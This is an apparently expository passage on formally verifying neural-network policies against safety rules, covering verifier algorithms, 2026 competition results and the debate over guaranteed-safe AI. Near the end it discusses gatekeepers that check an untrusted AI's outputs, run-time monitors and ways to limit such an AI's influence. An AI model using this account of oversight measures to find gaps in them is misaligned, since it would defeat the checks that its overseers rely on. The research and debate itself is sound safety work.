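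Attala and colleagues justify the tolerance in the 2025 paper by the "numerical instability" of a network's predictions, but rounding explains very little of the tolerance. Attala ran Java, C++ and Python versions of the Segway network on 30,000 inputs, and their outputs differed by at most 10⁻⁶. The tolerance of 0.085 is 85,000 times as large. If the controller's slopes are close to the network's, the boxes account for about 0.01 of the 0.085. Nearly all the rest allows for the difference between the controller and the function that training produced, which would remain in exact arithmetic.

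Comparing a network with an existing controller is still useful. The controller may be the only precise description of what the engineers want, and they may already have proofs about the rest of the software that depend on the controller. Conformance lets them reuse those proofs with a known error. If the tolerance is small enough, conformance also excludes the vehicle that never moves, which the rule v ≤ d allows.

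It is less clear why anyone would replace a formula containing just two multiplications with a network that can only approximate it. Replacement makes more sense when the original needs a lot of storage or computation. Attala cites an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which a network needed about a thousandth of the storage of the table it replaced. But such a table may not be monotone, in which case the 2025 method for Marabou would not apply. A network that avoided collisions better than the table would also fail conformance if its outputs differed from the table's by more than the tolerance.

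Other researchers start from the safety goal. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) uses the example of a car that must stay on the road despite a noisy position sensor and a strong, unpredictable cross-wind. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) likewise combines specialised solvers for the network with interactive theorem provers for the rest of the system. The goal of staying on the road already allows many different steering commands, so the network's errors matter only if they take the car off the road.

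An engineer can also combine the two approaches by taking the join of a widened reference and a safety rule. For the brakes, the reference could be v = d − 0.1 with a tolerance of 0.3, and the safety rule could be v ≤ d. The join allows every command from d − 0.4 to d, so a network may be up to 0.3 below the reference but only 0.1 above it. Plain refinement of the join then shows that the network is both safe and reasonably close to the old controller.

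## Checking the refinement condition on a network

Since a network has an output for every input, N refines R exactly when R allows N(x) for every input x in dom(R). Any x in dom(R) for which R forbids N(x) lies outside the competence domain, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network once on x.

A verifier turns this question into constraints that a counterexample would have to meet. A result of "sat" (satisfiable) comes with a counterexample, while "unsat" means no input meets the constraints, which proves refinement. A verifier can also run out of time or stop without an answer, which leaves the question open.

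### The query for the braking policy

Let d be any real number from 1 to 5. For the policy N(d) = 1 + ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3) and the rule v ≤ d, the query asks for a d with

1 ≤ d ≤ 5 and N(d) > d.

(R also limits the speed to between 0 and 3, which a full query would include. N stays between 1 and 3 on this range.)

The simplest method replaces every quantity with the interval it can lie in. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so N(d) lies between 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 4 − 0 = 5. A speed of 5 would break the rule for most distances, so the check is inconclusive. The network can't produce that speed, because the first ReLU reaches 4 only at d = 5 and the second is 0 only when d is at most 3.

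Splitting the range at d = 3 removes the problem, because each neuron is then either active throughout a piece or off throughout it:

- From 1 to 3, only the first neuron is active, so N(d) = 1 + (d − 1) = d.
- From 3 to 5, both are active, so N(d) = 1 + (d − 1) − (d − 3) = 3.

On the left the speed equals the distance, and on the right the speed is 3 and the distance is at least 3. The rule holds on both sides, so the answer is unsat.

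If we extend the query to distances from 0 to 5, a third piece appears. Below d = 1, both neurons are off and N(d) = 1, so every distance with 0 ≤ d < 1 is a counterexample. A solver usually returns just one, such as d = 0.5, where the vehicle drives a whole cell although only half a cell is free. It does not report the full range of distances that fail.

For d from 1 to 3, the policy moves the vehicle exactly as far as the rule permits, which causes two difficulties. Some tools cannot handle strict inequalities, and if an engineer writes N(d) ≥ d instead, the solver can return d = 2 as a counterexample even though the vehicle is safe there. Plain intervals also never prove the condition, however finely we slice the range, because on a slice of width w they only show that N(d) exceeds d by at most w. A safety margin makes a policy easier to verify. For example, the more cautious policy K(d)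 = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 4) leaves a whole cell spare, and plain intervals prove v ≤ d for it with four slices of width 1.

### Solving by cases and by bounds

One family of methods checks the network case by case, where each case fixes which neurons are active. Within a case, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly decide whether it breaks a linear rule. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, but many are impossible. In the braking policy, the second neuron can't be active while the first is off, which leaves three cases out of four. NeuralSAT, one such tool, uses a technique from logic solvers that derives a new constraint from each dead end, so that the search avoids similar ones.

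The other family computes bounds, but keeps them as formulas in the input instead of plain numbers. If a neuron's input z can be positive or negative, the method encloses ReLU(z) between straight lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z). For d from 1 to 5 the first neuron is never off, so only the second needs such a line, and

N(d) ≤ 1 + (d − 1) − α(d − 3) = d − α(d − 3).

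With α = 1 this gives N(d) ≤ 3, which is too weak to prove the condition at d = 1, while α = 0 gives N(d) ≤ d, which proves the condition without any splitting. Choosing the slope well can therefore save a great deal of work.

α,β-CROWN, which won the most recent competition for these tools, adjusts the slopes automatically. If the best bound is still too loose, it splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a strategy called branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that such methods, running on graphics processors, performed best, as they had the year before.

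Searches of this kind are a form of abstraction refinement, in which the verifier uses a false alarm, such as the impossible speed of 5, to find where to add detail. The tool NNV, for example, first simulates the network to look for a real counterexample. It then encloses the outputs loosely, then more tightly, and finally computes them exactly if time allows.

### Why the worst case is hard

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, credit the proof of hardness to Katz and colleagues, who showed how to turn 3-SAT into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

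To encode the puzzle as a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 then and 0 otherwise. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable gets two more neurons to rule these out. For a, they are ReLU(a) and ReLU(2a − 1), and ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero in this range only if a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does.

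The worst case may not be typical. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each. Half of the puzzles were solvable, and four tools gave the correct answer for all 100 networks.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It was originally a two-gigabyte table, too large for many aircraft computers, so its developers trained neural networks to approximate the table. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) describes 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: clear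 of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety requirements for these networks. One concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input region is

- a distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- a heading angle of at least 3.10 radians, so the aircraft fly almost directly towards each other;
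- speeds of at least 980 for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

In this region, "clear of conflict" must not be the network's preferred advisory. The relation R pairs every input in the region with every list of scores in which some other advisory beats "clear of conflict". R allows all four turns without ranking them, and inputs outside the region are not in dom(R).

Nine of the ten requirements concern only the order of the scores, as this one does. The exception is the 1,500-point limit that Albarghouthi uses as an example. Four requirements apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

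When Katz and colleagues first ran the queries, they took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT, took between one and six seconds for each of the first 50. The networks satisfy 139 of the requirements and violate 47, so about a quarter of the refinement claims are false. A network that passed every query could still lead an aircraft into danger over several decisions, and ruling that out requires a closed-loop analysis.

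### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition grew from 8 teams and 16 regular-track benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 queries, in 2026. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of these queries (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

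The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
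| Images, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Images, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool decided every query for only one image model in the table, the largest network. Some of that network's queries change a single pixel, which leaves most neurons fixed as either active or inactive. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound, and their designers had removed the easy queries.

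Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more neurons can switch between active and off within the query's input region, which makes the same requirement harder to prove.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes bounds without branching, decided 46% of the regular queries. On ACAS Xu, it decided 92 of 186 queries. Branching therefore matters a great deal even for ACAS Xu's networks, which have 300 neurons each. All of the networks are far smaller than a large language model. The smallest language model in Sheng and Lu's comparison has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet-16.

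### Verifiers that are wrong or disagree

The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, largely because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark that its own team designed to hide counterexamples from verifiers.

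The competition penalizes an incorrect "unsat" only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples the network and reports "unsat" when it finds no sign of a violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. It still earned full points for 115 such answers on ACAS Xu. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 requirements, while no other tool reported proving more than 123. That benchmark excludes queries for which an attack had found a counterexample, so it is poorly suited to exposing a false proof. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check.

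Verification tools sometimes contradict each other without penalty. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries, α,β-CROWN proved that the requirement held for 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples for 17. Because 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one query received both verdicts, and both earned points.

The likely cause is the new rule for borderline cases. A counterexample's input must meet the constraints exactly, but its output may miss them by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof. The braking policy shows why the organisers needed such a rule. At d = 2 it drives exactly two cells, so it satisfies v ≤ d, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would make this point look like a violation. A manufacturer can avoid the dispute by leaving a margin larger than the tolerance.

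### How much of the domain is safe

When a network fails the check, the engineer will want to know the whole competence domain, not just one input outside it. Preimage computation finds this set by working backwards from the allowed outputs to the inputs that produce them. For the braking policy, solving N(d) ≤ d on each piece gives the interval [1, 5] again.

For larger networks, listing every piece takes too long, but the same bounds that verifiers use can enclose the answer from both sides. Halve the range [0, 5] repeatedly, and mark a part as safe or unsafe once the bounds settle it:

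| Parts examined | Proved unsafe | Proved safe | Undecided | Unsafe share of [0, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to width 1.25 | none | 1.25 to 5 | 0 to 1.25 | 0% to 25% |
| Down to width 0.625 | 0 to 0.625 | 1.25 to 5 | 0.625 to 1.25 | 12.5% to 25% |
| Down to width 0.3125 | 0 to 0.9375 | 1.25 to 5 | 0.9375 to 1.25 | 18.75% to 25% |

The true share is 20%. Stopping early still gives a valid range, and the parts proved safe form a domain on which N certainly refines the rule. But with many inputs, the number of parts can grow exponentially. Marzari and colleagues note that computing the unsafe share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle.

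Random sampling takes much less computation and gives a statistical bound on the share of unsafe inputs. If 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly from dom(R) are all safe, then with 95% confidence that share is below about 0.1%. No finite sample can bring the bound to zero, so sampling cannot establish refinement on a continuous domain.

### Degrees of failure

An unsafe share gives every violation the same weight. Marzari and colleagues instead define several levels of acceptable output, each more permissive than the one before. These levels are specifications with the same domain, and each refines the next. The verifier looks for the strictest level that the network satisfies.

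The test used 50 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. At the strict level, the network must give the exact class for every altered copy of an image. The middle level allows confusion within groups, such as cats and dogs, and the loosest allows any error that doesn't confuse an animal with a vehicle.

| Loosest level accepted | Exact class proved | Looser level proved | Unsafe | Timed out |
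|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact class | 27 | not applicable | 11 | 12 |
| Same group | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

The number of timeouts falls because a looser requirement is easier to prove. At the loosest level, 45 of the 50 images have some guarantee, although only 27 have the one the designer originally wanted.

They also applied the method to a simulated robot that follows a person. In one situation, the person walks towards the robot, which should back away quickly. Under simulated glare or sensor noise, the robot stayed within a looser set of speed limits, but it broke even those when part of its depth image went black. An ordinary check would have classified all three cases as unsafe.

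Levels can also express a preference for the braking policy Q over N, which R alone could not. Q(d) = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 3) + ReLU(d − 4) breaks R only by driving faster than 3 when more than four cells are free. For every d from 0 to 5, Q satisfies a looser level that keeps v ≤ d but allows speeds up to 4. N violates this level because it drives into an obstacle at d = 0.

The analyst chooses the levels and needs a reason for the choice that does not depend on the results. Confusing a cat with a dog may be harmless in a robot that must stop for pets, but it is not harmless in a vet's diagnostic tool. An engineer who loosens the outputs after seeing the failures can make almost any network pass, and so can one who shrinks the domain.

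### Languages for writing the requirement

Even the rule v ≤ d is awkward to write in the original version of VNN-LIB, the format that competition tools share, because that version puts separate limits on inputs and outputs, and the rule compares the two. The designers of a benchmark about steering an aircraft on a taxiway solved the same problem by adding connections that copy the network's inputs to its output layer, where the requirement could refer to them. For the brakes, a modified network can output N(d) − d, and the requirement becomes that this output is never positive.

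CAISAR automates this kind of editing. Its language treats a network as a function that can appear anywhere in a formula, and the platform moves any part of a formula that a verifier doesn't support into the network itself. Alberti and colleagues connect it to nine verification tools. A specification can load a dataset and apply a requirement to every example in it, or feed the output of one network into another. One of their examples requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 on every input in a given range. This is conformance with a tolerance, where one network is the reference.

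Being able to mention two networks also makes relative correctness checkable. A new policy N′ is more correct than N exactly when no input x in dom(R) has

(x, N(x)) ∈ R and (x, N′(x)) ∉ R.

With Q as the new policy, d = 4.5 satisfies the query, because N drives 3 cells, which is acceptable, and Q drives 3.5, which is not. A proof that no input satisfies the query would rule out negative flips on the whole domain, whereas testing can rule them out only on the inputs tested.

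Vehicle, by Daggitt and colleagues, is also a typed language that treats networks as functions, but its main strength is connecting different tools. From one specification it can produce a penalty for training, queries for a verifier and a statement for a theorem prover. An engineer can then use the verified requirement as a lemma in a proof about the whole car. This makes Vehicle a more natural choice than CAISAR when a larger proof needs a result about a network, though CAISAR is better suited to comparing several networks or verifiers.

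Both languages address the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities in the requirement and the numbers the network receives. Suppose the braking network expects the distance divided by 5. If an engineer gives the verifier the range 1 to 5 without rescaling it, the verifier checks distances from 5 to 25 cells instead of the intended 1 to 5. If the specification includes the scaling step, the translation applies it automatically.

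VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's format, removes some of the earlier limits. It can express nonlinear conditions and requirements on several networks, and every regular benchmark in 2026 was available in it. On one benchmark available only in this version, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity requirements for ACAS Xu networks.

### Building the requirement into the network

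If a network fails the check, an engineer can retrain it and check again, but Leino and colleagues point out that this loop may never end. They instead add a final layer that corrects unsafe outputs. This layer handles requirements that combine a condition on the input with a condition on the order of the scores, as nine of the ten ACAS Xu requirements do.

For each input, the layer determines which requirements apply and whether the scores satisfy them. If they do not, it changes the scores to match an order that does. For example, if "clear of conflict" comes first for an input in the forbidden region, the layer moves another advisory ahead of it. If some order satisfies all the applicable requirements, the output does too, whatever the network's weights are, so refinement holds by construction.

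If the requirements contradict each other at some input, the layer returns a "no answer" value. Suppose one requirement ranks class 1 above class 0 when x ≤ 0.5, and another ranks class 0 above class 1 when x ≥ 0.5. Both apply at x = 0.5, so no ranking is acceptable there. The "no answer" value makes visible the kind of gap in the domain that was hidden in the rule v ≤ d − 1 at d = 0, but an aircraft would still need a fallback for such inputs.

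The correction keeps the network's first choice whenever the requirements permit it, so it can lower accuracy only when the requirements forbid the answer labeled correct in the data. On three benchmarks it added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds per decision, which is under 2% of the time available to a controller that decides 20 times a second. The delay depends on the requirements and the number of classes, not on the network's size. Finding a suitable order is also NP-complete, but Leino and colleagues expect hard cases to be rare in practice.

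Certified training includes bounds on the network's outputs in the training objective. This makes a proof more likely to succeed but does not guarantee one, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness.

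| CIFAR-10 network | Largest pixel change | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timed out after 1,000 seconds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |

Training for the larger change lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 points. At 2/255, the wider network has higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy. It may still be robust on as many images as the standard network, because the difference in certified accuracy is smaller than the increase in timeouts.

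*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) aims for a full guarantee by changing the architecture. It places two simple models beside a complex network, one computing a lower limit and the other an upper limit for the values the network passes to its final linear layer. The network clips any value outside these limits to the nearest one. Since clipping keeps the values within the limits, a solver needs to examine only the two simple models and the final layer to prove a requirement.

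Training alternates between improving accuracy and searching for counterexamples, which it then penalises. A last phase adjusts the simple parts until the search finds no more counterexamples. The guarantee holds only if this phase succeeds. The method covers requirements that compare two inputs, such as monotonicity, or fairness defined as requiring that changing only a protected attribute not change the output much. Francobaldi and colleagues report accuracy and running times competitive with those of methods built for a single type of requirement.

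In the braking example, such a guarantee can reduce performance if the upper model is too simple. If the upper limit is min(d, 3) and the lower limit is 0, clipping the output to these limits makes any network satisfy the rule and still allows every safe speed. But if the upper model must be a straight line through zero, the steepest line that never exceeds min(d, 3) between 0 and 5 is 0.6d. With three cells free, the vehicle may then drive at most 1.8 cells, even if the network correctly commands 3. A more flexible upper model would recover the lost speed but make the proof harder.

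Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the requirement rather than the method. In one of the SMiLE examples, a network learns the curve y = x³ under a requirement that limits how much its output can change over a short distance to half the curve's maximum change over the same distance. No network can satisfy that requirement and also follow the curve where it is steepest.

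## Whether the domain and the safety rule can be written down

A verifier can check a rule only after somebody has written it as a formula. That is easy for brakes that receive a distance, but many learned policies receive camera images or text. The most serious objection to refinement concerns these policies:

1. The refinement test needs a safety rule R and a domain dom(R), both stated in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.
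2. For images, language and open environments, nobody can state either of them that way.
3. Policies that deal with images, language and open environments are the ones that could do the most harm.

If all this is true, the test applies only where it matters least.

An engineer who wants a car to brake for people would like the domain to be "images containing a pedestrian", but no known formula on pixel values picks them out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a similar example. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually program the method, but cannot program the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

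A chatbot developer wants R to exclude "answers that cause harm". The domain is simple, because it contains every text a user could type, but the rule is missing. People usually agree on whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, so the pixels are enough to decide most cases even though nobody has the formula. But whether an answer causes harm depends on what happens afterwards. The same advice about a medicine can help one reader and injure another who has an allergy and didn't mention it. No set of question-and-answer pairs can separate these two cases, because the pair is the same in both.

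The conclusion goes too far, since controllers for brakes and aircraft take numerical inputs and can kill people when they fail. The objection still needs an answer for camera-based systems and chatbots.

### Rules stricter than the real requirement

An engineer can write a formal rule that refines the real requirement instead of writing down the requirement exactly. Because refinement is transitive, any policy that refines the formal rule also meets the real requirement. The engineer can therefore replace "images containing a pedestrian" with any definable set that contains all of those images, and the set of harmless answers with any definable subset of it.

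Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's, describes such a substitution in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Nobody can define the DNA sequences that are dangerous to humans, but a biosafety board can list sequences it considers safe. A gatekeeper program lets a synthesis machine make only the sequences on that list. The program's check is simple enough to prove correct, but whether every listed sequence is harmless remains the board's judgement.

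Substituting a set that can be defined for the one intended makes the policy less useful. The obvious definable set that contains every pedestrian image is the set of all images, and a car that brakes for every image never moves. The obvious definable set of harmless answers contains a fixed refusal and little else. Even a refusal can do harm if the user has asked how to stop someone bleeding.

Most partial requirements are weaker than the full safety requirement. They ban only a few definable harms, such as revealing a stored password. A proof that a policy obeys such a ban is useful, but it does not cover the other harms.

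Steven Byrnes argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that a list of bans will not be enough for an AI that could found and run a company by itself. A capable system that is trying to get things done will find gaps in the list if engineers enforce it literally. Enforcing the spirit of the list amounts to the single rule "Don't do bad things", which nobody knows how to guarantee either. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. That danger is much smaller for a policy that only turns a distance into a speed.

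### Neighbourhoods of known inputs

Local robustness gives image classifiers a domain that a verifier can use. For each image that people have labelled, the engineer defines a box of all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, and requires the network to give that label throughout the box. Because the labels come from people, a network that gives a stop sign the same wrong label throughout its box also fails the requirement.

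The boxes cover very little of the input space. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a box that lets each pixel vary by ε = 0.1 in either direction fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. A million boxes fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴².

These numbers exaggerate the problem, because almost all of the space is noise that no camera will produce. But real photographs fall outside the boxes too. If a camera moves enough to shift a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change from 0 to 1, and the new photograph is outside the box for any ε below 1. Pedestrians will stand in new places, so a car will hardly ever receive an image for which the proof holds.

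Increasing ε makes the requirement wrong before the domain is large enough to cover all images containing a pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes at night differs from the background by at most 0.1 in every pixel. With ε = 0.1, the box around that image includes a picture of the empty road, which the network must then label "pedestrian". If that picture is also in the collection, labelled "no pedestrian", the two requirements have no join and no network can satisfy both. Local robustness specifies resistance to noise and slight tampering well but is a poor substitute for a requirement on all images containing a pedestrian.

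### Rules about the road, assumptions about the camera

The engineer can also state the rule in terms of the road instead of the pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues, following Seshia and colleagues, point out that engineers can formally define safety for a whole vehicle even without a formal definition of correct object detection.

For the brakes, let d be the true free distance. A perception network estimates it from an image as d̂, and a controller chooses the speed v from d̂. Assume that the perception network never overestimates the distance by more than η:

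d̂ ≤ d + η.

If the controller refines the rule v ≤ max(d̂ − η, 0), then v ≤ d, because neither d̂ − η nor 0 can exceed d. An ordinary verifier can check the controller. The rule doesn't mention pedestrians because the vehicle has to stop for anything solid. A camera may confuse a person with a life-size poster of one, but this doesn't matter because braking is acceptable in both scenes.

The assumption about d̂ now contains everything that nobody could formalise. It depends on light, lenses and clothing as well as the network, so no proof can establish it for all real scenes. Testing can estimate how often it fails, but even a 0.1% failure rate at 20 images a second would mean a dangerous overestimate every 50 seconds on average. Separating the assumption from the proof doesn't make perception safe, but testers now know to measure overestimates, because underestimates only cause delays.

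This method does not help with harmful answers, because there is no measurable quantity comparable to distance, with known values at which an answer becomes safe.

### From outputs to outcomes

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to state such requirements in terms of outcomes. Without a world model, they write, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs. With a world model W and a set of acceptable outcomes, we can derive the relation:

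R_W = {(x, y) : every outcome that W allows after output y in situation x is acceptable}.

The rule R∞ for vehicles that brake gradually came from a small model of this kind. W must include everything that can happen and may include more, which Ammann calls a sound overapproximation. For example, a model can correctly predict a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide. One kind in the middle of their scale is a logical formula that uses neural networks to determine whether terms such as "pedestrian" apply. This makes "images containing a pedestrian" formal, because the network's output is a function of the pixels. But a policy can refine that specification and still miss every pedestrian that the classifying network misses.

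One proposal for modelling people is to list everything a person might do and require safety in every case. That can work on a road, where a pedestrian may step in any direction but only at a limited speed. But a chatbot's reader might do almost anything with an answer, so nearly every answer has some possible harmful outcome, and R_W has an almost empty domain. Ammann concedes that for natural language "formally specifying safety seems intractable".

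Ammann offers a way to take information from an untrusted AI on narrower tasks. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline to answer, which limits its influence to one bit. In the comments, a critic asks what fraction of economically valuable work has provably unique solutions.

### What the critics doubt

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers could use a verification tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software.

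No proof can connect the symbol "pedestrian" to actual people. Dickson raises the same problem for machines, asking how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can know that the machine on the bench is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. That may work for machines and programs, but "pedestrian" and "harm" still get their meaning from sensors and human judgement.

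The defenders reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that Dickson is wrong to say they promise zero failures, because a specification may set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that makes 20 decisions a second, an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of about 93% on the probability of staying safe for one hour.

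Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much the model must contain. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict whether a new virus is harmful, and in 2022 the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann would only check whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell, and accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the biology that such proposals need "wildly past the state of the art". Ammann's rule is again a stricter replacement for one that can't be defined, but unlike Omohundro's list of approved sequences, it depends on reliable predictions about proteins.

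In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and about powerful general AI when arguing that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the movement as a whole. Ammann's own list of suitable uses, which includes power grids and supply chains, leaves out the chatbots that most people have in mind. Hatfield-Dodds also considers run-time monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believes the guarantee. This objection is less convincing because the guarantee depends on assumptions, some of which a monitor can check.

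The two sides disagree less about proofs for general AI systems than they seem to. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model. The proposal is to have a gatekeeper check each output, much as a shield does. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) identifies a limit that more computing power cannot remove. Any one sound proof system can describe only a limited amount of information, and individual cases can contain more, so some safe outputs will never have a proof in that system. A gatekeeper can reject these outputs, but this again makes the AI system less useful.

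### Can AI write the world models?

Building world models by hand takes too long, so progress depends heavily on help from AI. Dickson expects that help to arrive too late, while Ammann expects it soon. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, with each language model making three attempts per game. Of the 135 results, 134 were internally consistent and could run, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly over the first three moves.

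Some mismatches are harmless, because the score also falls when a model splits one state into two. The language models also had their reasoning modes switched off. Still, these were games with known rules, and a valid proof based on the wrong model may not apply to the actual game. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that agents learn from experience, with a measurable error between the learned model and the simplified one that a verifier uses.

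The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the whole approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the programme's verification tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely.

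ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI, not to any failure of world models. But the domain and the rule are easiest to write down for software, because its inputs and outputs are already symbols. The new projects will therefore provide little evidence about whether they can be written down for pedestrians or harmful answers. The plan in the thesis is to move on to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports verified software, and denies only that it can replace work on AI safety.

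### What happens outside the domain

Even a well-written rule has a domain, and refinement permits any behaviour outside it. Take the braking rule v ≤ d for distances from 0 to 5 and the network

V(d) = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 3) + 10·ReLU(d − 5).

For distances d from 0 to 5, V drives min(d, 3) cells and refines the rule. At a distance of 6, it commands 13 cells. This can happen when an attacker makes the sensor report 6 or when the road has six free cells. In either case, the vehicle may crash even though the proof is correct.

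An attacker can also break the assumption about perception with a reading inside the domain, by making the sensor report 3 when no cell is free. V then satisfies the rule for the reading it receives, but the vehicle hits the obstacle.

One remedy is a fail-safe clause, which extends the rule to every possible input by requiring v = 0 for any reading outside 0 to 5. The extended rule refines the old one, and V fails it. A ReLU network has trouble meeting such a clause by itself because its output changes continuously with its input. If the output is 0 at every distance above 5, it must also be 0 at exactly 5, so no ReLU network can satisfy both this clause and a rule that requires movement at 5. A system can satisfy both if one line of ordinary code checks the reading first and overrides the network when the reading is out of range.

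That line is possible because the domain is an interval. For a policy that receives images, the code would have to recognise a normal road scene, which nobody can define. The clause also needs an action that is safe everywhere. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be dangerous, so a backup system has to bring the car to a safe state.

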